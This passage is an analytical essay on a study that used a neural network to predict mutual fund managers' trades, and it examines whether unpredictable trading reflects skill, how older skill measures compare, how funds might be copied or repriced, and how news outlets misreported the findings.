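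## Deciding whether unpredictability shows skill

Cohen and colleagues interpret the higher returns of hard-to-predict managers as a reward for skill. They base this on a model in which better managers do more of the work that a neural network can't predict. The model explains why a skilled manager might be hard to predict, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for unpredictability.

### The authors' model

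In the model of Cohen and colleagues, a manager produces alpha from routine work, R, and non-routine work, N:

alpha = A × [a × R^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is overall productivity and a is the weight on routine work. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Non-routine work, N, equals θ × e, where e is the manager's effort. That effort reduces the manager's payoff by e / z. Skilled managers have a higher θ, which makes their effort more productive, and a higher z, which makes that reduction smaller.

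Before AI, investors base pay on total activity, R + N, which an unskilled manager can easily raise with routine trades. The skilled manager then gains little from more demanding work, and both choose the same total, most of it routine. Economists call this outcome pooling.

After AI, investors can subtract the trades that the network predicts, which leaves N. Routine work no longer affects pay, so the model holds R fixed, and each manager chooses the effort that maximises alpha minus the cost of effort. That happens where a little more effort would add exactly as much alpha as it costs. Writing C for a × R^ρ and k for (1 − a) × θ^ρ, this first-order condition is

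A × k × e^(ρ−1) × [C + k × e^ρ]^((1−ρ)/ρ) = 1 / z

For example, let ρ = ½, A = 1, a = ½, R = 1 and θ = 1. Then C and k are both ½, alpha is (1 + √e)² / 4, and the condition becomes

(1 + √e) / (4√e) = 1 / z

| Skill (z) | √e | Effort (e) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

A manager with twice the skill puts in nine times the effort and produces 2.25 times the alpha. Investors can now tell the two managers apart by their N, which makes this a separating equilibrium.

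The third row shows how quickly effort grows, and at a skill of 4 the equation has no solution. One more unit of effort always adds more than A × k^(1/ρ), which is 0.25 here, so if a unit costs 0.25 or less, the manager always gains by doing more. A finite answer therefore requires A × k^(1/ρ) × z to be below 1, a condition that Cohen and colleagues don't state. The AI reviewing tool that Reuter used on the December draft flagged a similar problem with routine work. If that work were free, the model would put no limit on how much of it managers did. The February version gives it a small cost that rises with the amount.

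The study's main finding is that investors in hard-to-predict funds earned higher returns after fees than investors in similar funds. This is hard to match to either state of the model. After AI, pay equals alpha, so a skilled manager's investors keep none of the extra return. Before AI, skilled and unskilled managers both make little non-routine effort, so skill shouldn't show up as a difference in predictability. An appendix describes a mixed case, in which some investors can interpret the AI's output and others still reward total activity. That is probably closer to reality, but Cohen and colleagues don't use it to derive the gap in returns.

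They also argue in the appendix that AI makes society better off, because managers' extra effort makes share prices more informative. They concede that managers could offset some or all of the gain by adjusting their fees.

The data provide almost no evidence about the move from one state to the other, because they end in 2023. Reuter dated the start of the "after" state to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and counted 14 months of data from then on. The accuracy charts end even earlier, in the first quarter of 2023. Nearly all the evidence comes from years in which, under the model, investors couldn't tell skilled managers from unskilled ones.

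### A manager who trades at random

The model counts whatever remains after subtracting the predictable trades as productive effort, with no term for mistakes, whims or chance. Suppose a manager rolls a die to decide whether to buy, hold or sell each stock, with equal odds for each choice. In the long run, no network could predict more than a third of these decisions, so the manager would rank among the least predictable in the study without any skill.

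If investors started paying for unpredictability, unskilled managers could produce it by trading at random, for little more than the cost of the trades. It would then be hard to tell them from skilled managers, as it was before AI, when they made routine trades. Cohen and colleagues make a related point in their conclusion, noting that managers could disguise their behaviour to make it harder for such tools to find a pattern.

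At the Singapore lecture, the moderator, Timothy Tay of UBS, suggested that the unpredictable part might just be random. Cohen called the concern valid but answered that the harder-to-predict decisions had earned higher risk-adjusted returns consistently over decades.

This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability is just noise. Random traders should earn about what their peers earn, minus the cost of their extra trading. A group of only random traders would need luck to beat its peers for decades.

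But the risk adjustment doesn't account for luck. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Luck versus Skill* that it removes returns that take no skill to earn, such as those from holding high-beta stocks. To rule out luck, a study needs a long record and sound standard errors. This study has a long record, but its evidence from ranking funds becomes borderline after a rough correction for overlapping returns.

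Cohen's answer also concerns the average of a group, which can hide a lot of random trading. Suppose 60 of 100 hard-to-predict managers trade at random and trail their peers by 0.30 points a year because of trading costs, while the other 40 are skilled and beat them by 1.35 points. The average is

0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × 1.35 = 0.36 points

which is what the least predictable fifth earned in the study. In this invented case, an investor who picked one of these funds for its unpredictability would probably end up with a random trader.

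More than half of the published gap comes from the most predictable managers doing badly. A random trader who matched the average would also beat them, so that part of the gap is weak evidence that unpredictable managers are skilled.

Researchers could measure directly how much chance can explain. In *Malkiel's monkeys*, Dumontier and Serfaty suggest another way to assess managers, based on Burton Malkiel's claim that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts could pick stocks as well as experts do. For this study, researchers could shuffle each fund's unexpected purchases and sales among its stocks a few thousand times, keeping the number of each the same. If the real trades earned no more than the shuffled ones, there would be little reason to credit the managers with skill.

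Company earnings would provide another check. Baker, Litov and colleagues found stock-picking skill in the average fund. They studied trades rather than holdings because trading costs money and may trigger taxes, so a trade is more likely than an old holding to reflect new information. In *Information Content When Mutual Funds Deviate from Benchmarks*, Jiang, Verbeek and Wang (2014) found that stocks had higher returns when active funds held them in larger proportions than their benchmarks did. The companies behind these stocks also tended to report better earnings than analysts expected.

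Funds can push up a stock's price by continuing to buy it, but they can't raise the company's profits that way. So if companies whose shares managers unexpectedly bought later reported better earnings than those whose shares they unexpectedly sold, that would be much stronger evidence of skill than the returns alone. Cohen and colleagues already have data on earnings surprises, so this test should be easy to add.

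### Flows, style and other explanations

Even if the gap in returns is real, the managers' judgment may not be the cause. Reuter was not yet convinced that unpredictable trades involve more effort and proposed several other explanations.

Investors' withdrawals and deposits force managers to trade. Reuter suggested, citing a 1999 paper by Roger Edelen, that funds with volatile flows may therefore have both more predictable trading and lower returns. When investors withdraw money, a manager may have to sell at a bad price, and a network given the fund's past flows may predict the sale. Cohen and colleagues' results don't settle whether this happens, because their coefficient on flows implies the opposite of what they say it shows about withdrawals.

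To test this, researchers would need to separate forced trades from discretionary ones. A rough method is to subtract the fund's net flow from the change in each position. If investors withdraw 5% of a fund and the manager cuts a holding by 5%, the discretionary change is zero, though it would count as a sale in the study. If the manager cuts the holding by 12%, about 7 points are discretionary. Reuter asked whether discretionary trades are also the ones the network fails to predict. If they are, and the return gap remains when only discretionary trades are counted, flows do not explain it.

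Reuter also raised style drift as a possible explanation. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the gap is almost the same when measured in alphas, which adjust for differences in style.

A stricter test would add the average return of a fund's peer group to the usual factor model, as Hunter, Kandel and colleagues do in *Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation with Active Peer Benchmarks*. That regression estimates how closely each fund follows its peers. Cohen and colleagues instead subtract the peer average, which assumes that every fund moves one for one with its peers.

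Reuter also mentioned research by Gerard Hoberg, Nitin Kumar and Nagpurnanand Prabhala, who found that skill persists when a fund's portfolio is unusual for its style. A manager who owns stocks that few rivals hold might be hard to predict simply because those stocks are unusual, and might also face less competition for good investments. Cohen and colleagues' regression with active share only partly accounts for this, because a fund can differ greatly from the S&P 500 and still own the same stocks as many similar funds. The regression would also need a measure of overlap with other funds of the same style.

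One of the study's results counts against this explanation. Cohen and colleagues report that trades are easier to predict in stocks that few funds hold, and suggest that such stocks fit a fund's particular strategy, which the network can learn. That would mean an unusual portfolio makes a manager more predictable. But the stock-level regressions behind this result have serious problems, so it is weak evidence.

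Other omitted variables could matter. ChatGPT's critique of the draft, which Reuter partly shared, included the objection that the paper has no instrument, something that changes a manager's predictability without affecting returns in any other way. It also listed industry specialisation as a possible hidden cause. LeCompte's *Indicators of Persistent Fund Manager Outperformance* summarises a study of funds from 1984 to 2003 in which the 5% most concentrated in a few industries beat the market by 1.85% a year after expenses, while the 5% least concentrated trailed it by 0.6%. If specialists are also harder to predict, the network's accuracy could partly reflect specialisation. Adding industry concentration to the return regressions would show how much.

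Good returns could even make a fund less predictable. A fund that does well attracts money, the manager has to invest it, and the sudden purchases are hard for the network to predict. If the good performance then continues for a while, the unpredictability will seem to have come before the high returns. But the link between accuracy and later returns remains in regressions that control for past returns, so this can't easily explain all of it.

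Researchers could check for unmeasured causes by following managers who change jobs. If a manager stays hard to predict and keeps beating peers at a new fund company, with different clients and colleagues, those results would be difficult to attribute to anything specific to the old fund.

### Earlier measures of the same idea

The idea that good managers do things outsiders can't easily explain is at least two decades old. The closest predecessor to the network's accuracy comes from Kacperczyk and Seru (2007), in *Fund Manager Use of Public Information*. They measured how much of a manager's trading followed changes in public information, for which they used stock analysts' recommendations. For each fund and quarter, they ran this regression across the fund's stocks:

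% change in holding = b0 + b1 × Δrec(1) + b2 × Δrec(2) + b3 × Δrec(3) + b4 × Δrec(4) + error

where Δrec(1) is the latest earlier change in a stock's average recommendation, Δrec(2) the one before it, and so on. Reliance on public information, or RPI, is the regression's R-squared, the share of variation that it explains:

RPI = 1 − (variance of error / variance of % change in holding)

An RPI of 0.25 means that past recommendations account for a quarter of the variation in a fund's trading. In Kacperczyk and Seru's theory, unskilled managers react more to public news because they have no other information, while skilled managers also have private information. As the theory predicts, funds with a high RPI performed worse. The sample covered about 1,700 funds from 1993 to 2002, according to LeCompte.

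The LSTM uses far more inputs than RPI and can learn more complicated patterns, but random trading can look like skill under both measures. The manager who trades by rolling a die would have an RPI close to zero and so would look well informed.

Abdesaken (2011), in *On the Precision of Public Information and Mutual Fund Performance*, tested a variant of the original measure on 1,220 funds from 2003 to 2009. The variant measures how managers respond to changes in how much analysts disagree, rather than to changes in analysts' average opinion. Funds that responded more again did worse, but the effect was smaller, and Abdesaken argued that the original measure overstated it.

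Another measure needs only returns. In *Mutual Fund's R2 as Predictor of Performance* (2013), Amihud and Goyenko regressed each fund's return on standard factors and treated a low R-squared as a sign of active stock selection. In a draft of the paper, funds that were in both the lowest fifth by R-squared and the highest fifth by past alpha went on to earn an alpha of 2.5%. Requiring a high past alpha helps exclude funds that are merely erratic, but Cohen and colleagues don't require it in their ranking.

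If prediction accuracy, RPI and R-squared all captured the same skill, they should pick out similar managers. They only partly do. In the table, a lower score is supposed to mean more skill:

| | Prediction accuracy | RPI | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger funds | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Older funds | Higher | Lower | Not reported |
| Longer-serving managers | Higher | Not reported | Lower |
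| Funds with higher fees | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The RPI results come from a summary in Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper. Long-serving managers look less skilled by prediction accuracy and more skilled by R-squared. The two measures may disagree partly because Cohen and colleagues compare each fund with itself over time, while Amihud and Goyenko compare different funds. Still, a manager can be distinctive by one measure and ordinary by another. The three measures agree only on fees, which are higher for managers who look distinctive.

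In 2009, Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto introduced active share, which measures how much a fund's holdings differ from its benchmark. They found that funds with higher active share did better. Swedroe writes that later data didn't support this, and that no follow-up study found that active share could predict mutual fund performance, alone or in combination with other measures. Cremers co-wrote one of those studies, published in 2022, on accounts that managers run for individual clients. Cohen and colleagues did find a positive link between active share and returns in their regressions, so the question isn't as settled as Swedroe suggests.

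*Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds* (Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng, 2005) uses a different measure, the return gap, which is a fund's reported return minus what its last disclosed holdings would have earned if the manager had left them alone. If those holdings would have returned 4.0% and the fund returned 4.5%, the gap is 0.5 percentage points. LeCompte reports that the tenth of funds with the highest gaps later beat the market by 1.2% a year, while the tenth with the lowest trailed it by 2.2%.

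Random trading would not produce a high return gap for long, because the trades would cost money and add nothing on average. The return gap can therefore help distinguish skilled managers who are hard to predict from those who trade at random. Reuter proposed sorting funds by both return gap and prediction accuracy. If hard-to-predict funds do well only when they also have a high return gap, unpredictability is a sign of skill only in managers whose trades add value.

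In *Judging Fund Managers by the Company They Keep* (2002), Randolph Cohen, Joshua Coval and Ľuboš Pástor rated managers by how closely their decisions resembled those of managers with strong records. By that standard, a manager whose trades are easy to predict from those of successful rivals could be a good choice.

### How well the older measures lasted

Jones and Mo (2021), in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Mutual Fund Predictors*, ranked funds by each such measure and compared the alphas of the top and bottom groups. The difference shrank by at least half after the period covered by the original research.

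Jones and Mo found that the differences were even larger before the original samples began, as Swedroe points out, which looks more like a gradual decline than the result of data snooping. If researchers had tried many measures and journals had published the ones that happened to work, the differences should be large in the original sample and small both before and after it. Jones and Mo attributed the decline mainly to arbitrage, as hedge funds and other traders corrected the mispricing from which skilled managers had profited. They attributed a smaller part to competition between mutual funds, and found no evidence that investors or managers had learned from the research.

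If the gap between hard- and easy-to-predict funds followed the same pattern, it would shrink from 0.79 points to less than 0.40. The 0.79 figure may already reflect some of that decline, since the study's data include years of heavy arbitrage. But if the gap between stocks has grown in recent years, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, their measure is an exception. In Singapore, Cohen said he generally expected patterns to weaken once people identify and exploit them.

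In a newer study, *Forecasting Mutual Fund Performance*, Müller, Pugachyov and Weigert (2024) rebuilt 19 predictors using 4,416 US stock funds from 1985 to 2022. They ranked the funds by each predictor and measured the later alpha of the top tenth minus that of the bottom tenth, giving larger funds more weight. Their six-factor model adds momentum to the five-factor model. The table shows their monthly figures multiplied by 12 to make them annual.

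| Predictor | Expected sign | Top minus bottom tenth, % a year | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | − | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Return gap | + | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Active share | + | −2.04 | −1.85 |
| Industry concentration | + | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Active weight | + | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| All 19 combined | + | 4.56 | 3.23 |

R-squared and the return gap had almost no predictive power, and active share predicted the opposite of what was expected, though not reliably. Müller and colleagues did not use the index providers' benchmark data, so their active share may differ from the original. They note that Jones and Mo found a significant result for the return gap even after the original sample, so its failure here may depend on how researchers build the data. They did not test RPI, because they left out analysts' forecasts.

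Active weight compares a fund's holdings with the same stocks weighted by company size. Unlike active share, it held up well in tests. Both measures are meant to show how far a manager departs from a neutral portfolio, so their different results show that the choice of comparison can matter a great deal.

The average single predictor produced a difference of only 0.95% a year, which was not statistically significant. Combining all 19 predictors produced a difference of 4.56%. Müller and colleagues think each predictor is a noisy sign of skill, and that averaging them cancels much of the noise. The top tenth of funds by the combined score still had no significant alpha of its own, although it beat the average index fund in the sample by 1.80% a year.

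Prediction accuracy may likewise be more useful in combination than alone. Cohen and colleagues compare it only with active share and past returns, so it is unclear whether it adds anything to the other measures. Müller and colleagues have published their code, so someone with access to the fund data could test this by adding accuracy as a twentieth predictor.

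## Using the result to copy funds, choose them and set pay

A prediction can be useful even if nobody knows what makes a manager predictable. Outsiders might use the network to copy a fund or trade ahead of it, investors might use its accuracy to choose between funds, and fund companies might use it to set pay. All of these uses require information beyond the 71% figure.

### Copying a fund

The finance blogger mrzepczynski (2026) reasons in *Mimicking managers for profit?* that anyone who can mimic a manager's behaviour should be able to build a portfolio with similar returns. Cohen and colleagues did not build such a portfolio, and trade directions alone aren't enough to build one.

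Suppose a manager and a copier each start with $40,000 in company A, $40,000 in B and $20,000 in C. The network correctly predicts that the manager will buy A, sell some of B and keep C. The manager moves $30,000 from B to A. The copier knows only the directions and moves $2,000 from B to A, which is 5% of each position and well above the study's 1% threshold.

| | Trade direction | Manager, after trading | Copier, after trading | Return next quarter |
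|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | $70,000 | $42,000 | +20% |
| B | Sale | $10,000 | $38,000 | −10% |
| C | Hold | $20,000 | $20,000 | +5% |
| Value a quarter later | | $114,000 | $105,600 | |

The manager earns 14% and the copier 5.6%. Without trades, both would earn 5%. The copier gets every direction right but captures only 0.6 of the 9 percentage points that the manager's trades add.

The timing of trades within a quarter also matters to a copier. If the manager buys A at $50 in early April and the copier buys it at $60 in late June, both have bought in the same quarter, but the copier has missed a 20% gain. The 71% covers only stocks that a fund has held for eight quarters, so it doesn't measure how well the network predicts purchases of new companies.

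A much older way to copy a fund is to wait for its list of holdings and buy what is on it. The list is out of date, but it shows the size of every position and includes new purchases. Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004), in *Copycat Funds*, built hypothetical funds that did this in the 1990s. Each copycat bought the disclosed portfolio two months after the end of a half-year and kept it for six months, so its information was between two and eight months old. They assumed a copycat cost 0.20% a year to run, the same as a Vanguard index fund. The table shows the original's return minus the copycat's, in percentage points over six months, with the size of the t-statistic in brackets.

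| | 20 high-fee funds | 100 of the largest funds |
|---|---|---|
| Original's average expenses, per year | 1.44% | 0.91% |
| Gap before expenses | +0.42 (2.00) | +0.13 (1.34) |
| Gap after expenses | −0.24 (1.13) | −0.25 (2.49) |

The originals did slightly better before expenses, but the copycats did better after expenses because their costs were lower. The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak. When Frank and colleagues adjusted for market exposure, the advantage over the large funds fell from 0.25 to 0.17 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also ignored the gap between buying and selling prices, which a real copycat would have to pay.

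The gap before expenses is a rough limit on what a trade-predicting network could add for someone copying these funds. A copier who made every trade at the same time and in the same size as the manager would have earned 0.13 to 0.42 points more over six months than one who used the old list. A network that predicts only some of the directions would add less, and might add nothing, because the correctly predicted positions earned less than the others in Cohen and colleagues' results.

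Verbeek and Wang (2013), in *Better than the original?*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using about 3,000 funds from 1985 to 2008 and including trading costs. The average copycat roughly matched its original after all costs. Copying past winners worked better. According to a summary by Handley (2013), in *Better Than the Original?*, this beat 90% of active funds, but it did so as a low-cost momentum strategy, which doesn't require finding a skilled manager. Handley adds that the 2004 rule requiring quarterly disclosure helped copycats at the expense of the original funds' investors.

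### Trading ahead of a fund

Predicting whether a fund will buy or sell is more valuable to someone who wants to trade before the fund does. If several funds are about to buy a stock, their orders may push up its price, and a trader who already owns it can sell to them at a profit.

Traders were anticipating mutual funds' trades long before Cohen and colleagues trained their network. Shive and Yun (2013), in *Are mutual funds sitting ducks?*, studied trades that funds make because investors add or withdraw money. When these flows were going to change funds' demand for a stock by 1% of its trading volume in the next quarter, hedge funds and similar institutions traded 0.29% to 0.45% of volume in the current quarter in anticipation. The effect was stronger when funds had to disclose their holdings quarterly. Alpha Architect's *Are Mutual Funds Sitting Ducks?* (2014) quotes an earlier version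 of the abstract, in which hedge funds that did one standard deviation more of this anticipatory trading earned 0.9 percentage points more alpha a year.

*Do Short-Sellers Profit From Mutual Funds?* (Arif, Ben-Rephael and Lee, 2014) found a similar pattern in daily data. Short-sellers tended to sell when mutual funds were buying, and their trades predicted returns up to three times as well when they did. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), following the short-sellers earned a risk-adjusted return of 1.41% over three months when funds were trading the other way, and 0.04% when they weren't. This is partly because funds often keep buying or selling a stock for days or weeks once they start.

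None of this required a neural network for each fund, so the LSTM may add little for traders who already forecast flows. The model also gives the same label to a manager who adds 2% to a position and one who triples it, but a trader needs to know whether the funds' combined orders will be large enough to move the price.

Trading ahead could still help explain the study's results. Cohen and colleagues suggest that markets may anticipate predictable trades and price them in quickly. If so, some of the most predictable managers may have good ideas but lose part of the profit to faster traders.

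But predictable trading doesn't always hurt a fund straight away. Lou (2012), in *A Flow-Based Explanation for Return Predictability*, added up the trades that all mutual funds made because investors put money in or took it out. The predictable part of this trading was associated with higher stock and fund returns over the following year, though the gains later reversed. Cohen and colleagues followed funds for only four quarters, so this effect would tend to help predictable funds that were receiving money during that period.

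### Choosing a fund

The paper gives no scores for individual funds, so an investor looking for a hard-to-predict one would have to calculate a fund's score. That requires seven years of the fund's holdings, along with the network's other inputs. The investor would also need scores for hundreds of other funds, because a fund's quintile depends on how its score ranks against theirs.

A score from a single quarter is also noisy. Suppose a fund belongs in the middle of the ranking, and a network has a 71% chance of being right on each of its 20 scored positions, independently of the others. If the scores of all funds follow a bell curve with the published standard deviation of 14 points, the least predictable fifth of funds score below about 59% and the most predictable fifth above about 83%. This fund would land in one of those two groups by luck about 22% of the time. Averaging several quarters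 would reduce the noise, but the investor would have to wait for them.

Powell (2026), in *AI can predict 71% of what your fund manager does*, objects that investors have to identify good managers before they outperform. A manager who looks unpredictable now may only be in a noisy period, and Powell thinks investors would need decades of returns to be confident that the manager was skilled.

In the study, lasting differences between funds seem to explain most of the variation in prediction accuracy, so a fund that is hard to predict probably tends to stay that way. Investors also need these funds' high returns to last, and there is much less evidence for that.

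Professionals don't seem to find the task easy either. In *Detecting superior mutual fund managers*, Philips and Pukthuanthong compared funds' trades in consecutive periods to find real funds that were copying rivals. The copycats chose funds with high past returns and large inflows, but the performance of those funds reversed after the copying began. Cambridge Judge Business School concludes in its summary that this leaves little hope for the average investor. Philips and Pukthuanthong add that if superior managers exist, their skill probably comes from private information. That fits the idea that the best trades are hard to predict, but it also means outsiders can't easily check whether a surprising trade was a good one.

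Investors could instead use machine learning to predict returns directly. A 2026 working paper by Christian Breitung, Manuel Mazidi, Sebastian Müller and Florian Weigert does this for more than 12,500 active stock funds worldwide from 1987 to 2022. Weigert says in TUM's *Can AI Help Identify the Mutual Funds That Will Outperform?* (2026) that the strongest predictors were a fund's past alpha and its statistical significance. Costs also mattered. An investor can calculate all of these without knowing the fund's trades.

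Models trained on funds from around the world consistently beat models trained on one market, even at choosing American or European funds. Cohen and colleagues apparently trained each network on a single fund's history instead. That makes sense for learning one manager's habits, but it leaves out data from other funds that could help a model predict performance. Weigert and colleagues want to add portfolio holdings and manager characteristics next, and the accuracy with which a manager's trades can be predicted would be a natural addition.

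### The gap in returns and the gap in fees

If the ranking did work, its value would depend on which fund the investor would otherwise own.

| Switch | Gain in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| From a Q5 fund to a Q1 fund | 0.79 |
| From the average fund in the category to a Q1 fund | 0.36 |
| From a typical active fund to an index fund, saving in fees | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The first two rows are American returns after fees. The third uses Powell's 2026 figures for British funds, so the comparison is approximate. The 0.79 points look large enough to cover the extra cost of an active fund, but only someone leaving a Q5 fund would gain that much. For an investor in an average active fund, moving to an index fund saves more than moving to a Q1 fund would gain. The saving is also known in advance, while the 0.79 points are an uncertain estimate.

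In Powell's example, a £200,000 portfolio that earns 7% a year before fees grows over 20 years to about £753,000 in an index fund charging 0.15%, and to about £660,000 in an active fund charging 0.85%. If the active fund were in Q1 and earned an extra 0.36 points every year, it would reach about £706,000, which makes up only half of the difference. This calculation generously assumes that the advantage lasts 20 years, when the study measured it over one year.

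### Repricing predictable work

In the Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives republished, Cohen said the policy implication was "less about replacing managers wholesale and more about repricing" their work. Cohen thinks the skilled part of that work is real but small.

Cohen and colleagues don't say how to calculate the new price. The simplest rule would charge a low rate for the predictable share of trades and the full rate for the rest. The average management fee in their sample is 0.78% a year. With an assumed 0.10% for routine work, the new fee would be

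0.71 × 0.10% + 0.29 × 0.78% = 0.30%

For a fund of $700 million, that would cut the annual fee from about $5.5 million to $2.1 million.

This rule assumes that a predictable decision takes little work. Suppose a company reports bad results, and the manager spends two weeks studying its accounts before deciding to keep the shares. If the network predicted a hold, the rule counts the decision as routine, even though selling might have lost the fund's investors money. The rule also gives a tiny position the same weight as the fund's largest.

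Routine trades can be necessary, for instance to manage cash and risk, without being expensive. Index funds also handle deposits and withdrawals, and they charge very little, which supports Cohen's argument. The rules behind the trades are harder to price. If a manager always trims a stock when it reaches 5% of the fund, a network can learn to predict the sale, but someone first had to decide that 5% was the right limit.

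Powell goes further and advises investors to get the routine 71% at index-fund prices, but an index fund can't provide it. Index funds hold the market and don't copy a manager's predictable trades. The 71% is also a share of the directions of a fund's trades, not of its money or returns.

### What fund companies know and pay

A fund company could apply Cohen's principle to its own staff, but it needs the network less than an outsider does. It knows why its managers trade, and the size and date of every trade. Reuter points out that it can already separate their alpha from exposure to known risks and see how investor flows affect returns.

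Reuter's income data also cover a group of "hybrid" managers between the purely passive and purely active ones.

| | Passive only | Hybrid | Active only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of managers | 45 | 48 | 650 |
| Mean income | $272,000 | $383,000 | $751,000 |
| Median income | $222,000 | $254,000 | $380,000 |
| Standard deviation | $202,000 | $330,000 | $1,041,000 |

Hybrid managers earn more than passive managers and less than active ones, which fits Reuter's expectation. But the typical hybrid manager earns only $32,000 more than the typical passive manager, and active managers may earn more simply because their funds charge more.

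Reuter wants a test of whether less predictable active managers earn more, but that might need a larger sample than these 650 managers. Their incomes vary so widely that the estimated difference in pay for each standard deviation of prediction accuracy would have a standard error of about $41,000 (1,041,000 / √650). The difference would have to be about $82,000, or more than a fifth of the median income, to reach a t-statistic of 2. Comparing percentage differences in pay would help, because it would reduce the influence of a few very high earners. Researchers would also need to account for fund size, which could affect both pay and predictability.

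If hard-to-predict managers already earn more, employers were rewarding whatever makes them different without needing the network. That would count against the assumption in Cohen and colleagues' model that nobody could tell skilled managers from unskilled ones before AI. If they don't earn more, employers may have overlooked a sign of skill, or they may know from their private data that being hard to predict isn't one. Reuter also asked whether predictable managers are more likely to lose their jobs, which the study doesn't examine.

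### Managers who disguise their trades

No fund company, regulator or rating agency is publicly known to have used prediction accuracy to judge managers. Reuter mentioned better regulation and ratings only as possible effects of AI. Powell acknowledges that the study doesn't change the rules, but thinks investors could use it to question fees under Britain's Consumer Duty, which makes price and value a priority for the financial regulator.

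Cohen and colleagues warn that anyone who adopts the measure will give managers a reason to disguise their trading, and the study's 1% threshold would make this very cheap. For example, a $700 million fund might have 75 equal, long-held positions of about $9.3 million each, and the network might predict its trades with 71% accuracy. If the manager bought 1.1% more of 15 stocks that the network had correctly predicted the fund would hold, those 15 predictions would become wrong and accuracy would fall to 51%, low enough to move the fund from the middle of the ranking to the least predictable fifth. The purchases would total about $1.5 million. If buying the shares and later selling them cost 0.3%, the disguise would cost less than $5,000.

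Frank and colleagues had already considered this kind of camouflage as a defence against copycats, and noted that it confuses a fund's own investors and raises its trading costs. A network retrained on the new trades could learn to predict the small purchases if they followed a regular pattern, but not if the manager picked the stocks at random.

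## Checking the news reports and the claim that AI can replace managers

Cohen and colleagues used a neural network to predict fund managers' trades, but the network never chose a stock or ran a portfolio. Several outlets nevertheless reported that AI could do the managers' jobs. Entrepreneur's *New Harvard Study Shows AI Could Replace Most Mutual Fund Managers* adds that thousands of high-paying finance jobs could be automated. Levine's Bloomberg column *AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund* (2026) has a similar headline. QOSHE's *Harvard study shows AI stock trading rivals many picks* (2026) treats the predictions as if they were the AI's own trades.

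The table compares some of these claims, and others from Klement's column for Reuters and Powell's article, with the study.

| Source | Claim | What the study did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | AI could replace most fund managers | It predicted the direction of managers' trades |
| Klement | AI learned how "thousands" of managers decide | It modelled 1,706 funds and gave no number of managers |
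| Klement | AI predicted trades for the next quarter or the following year | It predicted only the next quarter's trades |
| Klement | Hard-to-predict managers tend to beat the broader market | They beat the average fund in their category |
| Powell | Within a fund, unpredictable positions did 0.79% better over four quarters | The 0.79 points separate two groups of funds; the gap between positions was 0.91 points a year |
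| Powell | The predicted trades "lost money" | Correctly predicted positions returned 7.07% a year |
| Powell | Stocks traded by the least predictable managers earned 424 basis points of alpha | The 424 are a gap in plain returns, between stocks ranked by how predictable the trades in them were |
| Powell | The naive baseline does little better than chance | It was right 52% of the time, against 33% for random guesses among three answers |

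Klement may be right about the thousands of managers, since the 1,706 funds in the sample average 3.6 managers each and could easily have employed that many people over three decades. The claim about the broader market is a more serious error, because a reader might give up an index fund for an active fund that only beats other active funds.

The Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives republished was more careful. Its reporters, Justina Lee and Henry Ren, wrote that the model predicts the direction of trades but not their size, a limitation the researchers plan to work on. They also wrote that a manager is unlikely to get the same results simply by being random. Powell also told readers that the model doesn't forecast trade sizes or returns.

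### Whether the alpha came from the other 29%

Klement writes that managers' alpha came mostly from the 29% of trades that the AI failed to predict. Cohen told Bloomberg that these trades "are where genuine alpha lives". The study's figures only partly support this claim.

Wrongly predicted positions had higher alphas than correctly predicted ones, but there were far fewer of them, so they could still have contributed less to a fund's total alpha. If all positions are the same size, each group's contribution is its alpha multiplied by its share of the portfolio. The table applies this formula to the published alphas, in percent a year before fund fees.

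| Risk model | Alpha, wrongly predicted | Alpha, correctly predicted | Contribution of the 29% | Contribution of the 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Four-factor | 2.18 | 1.28 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Five-factor | 0.62 | −0.46 | 0.18 | −0.33 |

Under the three-factor model, the two groups contribute about equally to the alpha. Under the four-factor model, most of the alpha comes from the trades the network predicted. Klement's statement holds only under the five-factor model, the only one in which the predicted positions have a negative alpha.

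### Klement's explanation

Klement also suggests why some managers are hard to predict. Suppose company A is an obvious value stock, so every value manager already owns it. Company B looks cheap too, but it has tough competitors or poor management, and a manager has to judge whether the low price is deserved. If a manager sees something in B that isn't in the data, an AI will struggle to predict the purchase. If the manager is right, B's shares will probably rise much more than A's.

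This explanation is plausible, but it is Klement's own. Cohen and colleagues did not test it or measure how clearly a stock fits a fund's style. The 71% figure also excludes first purchases, such as a manager's decision to buy company B. They could test the idea by ranking each value fund's stocks by how cheap they look, then checking whether the network makes more mistakes on borderline stocks and whether surprising purchases of those stocks earn more.

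The column also describes a working paper by Pietro Bini of Boston University and colleagues, who asked four language models (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) questions that economists use to measure human biases. According to Klement, the models' answers were largely free of bias when a well-known formula gave the solution. Such biases include the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a coin is due to land on tails after a run of heads) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how rare something is).

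For example, suppose 1% of companies commit accounting fraud, and a test flags 90% of those companies but also 10% of the honest ones. Many people would assume that a flagged company is probably guilty. The actual probability is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8.3%

The models were as biased as most people on questions that called for judgment instead of a formula. Klement attributes this to training data that people wrote, and concludes that human investors may still outperform AI on such questions.

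That conclusion doesn't follow from the model's bias alone, because a model that is as biased as most people is no worse than most people. To gain an advantage from the model's bias, an investor has to be less biased than the average person, and Klement describes no evidence about which investors are. Besides, Cohen and colleagues' network is not a language model, so biases in language models don't explain its errors.

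### Predicting a manager and beating one

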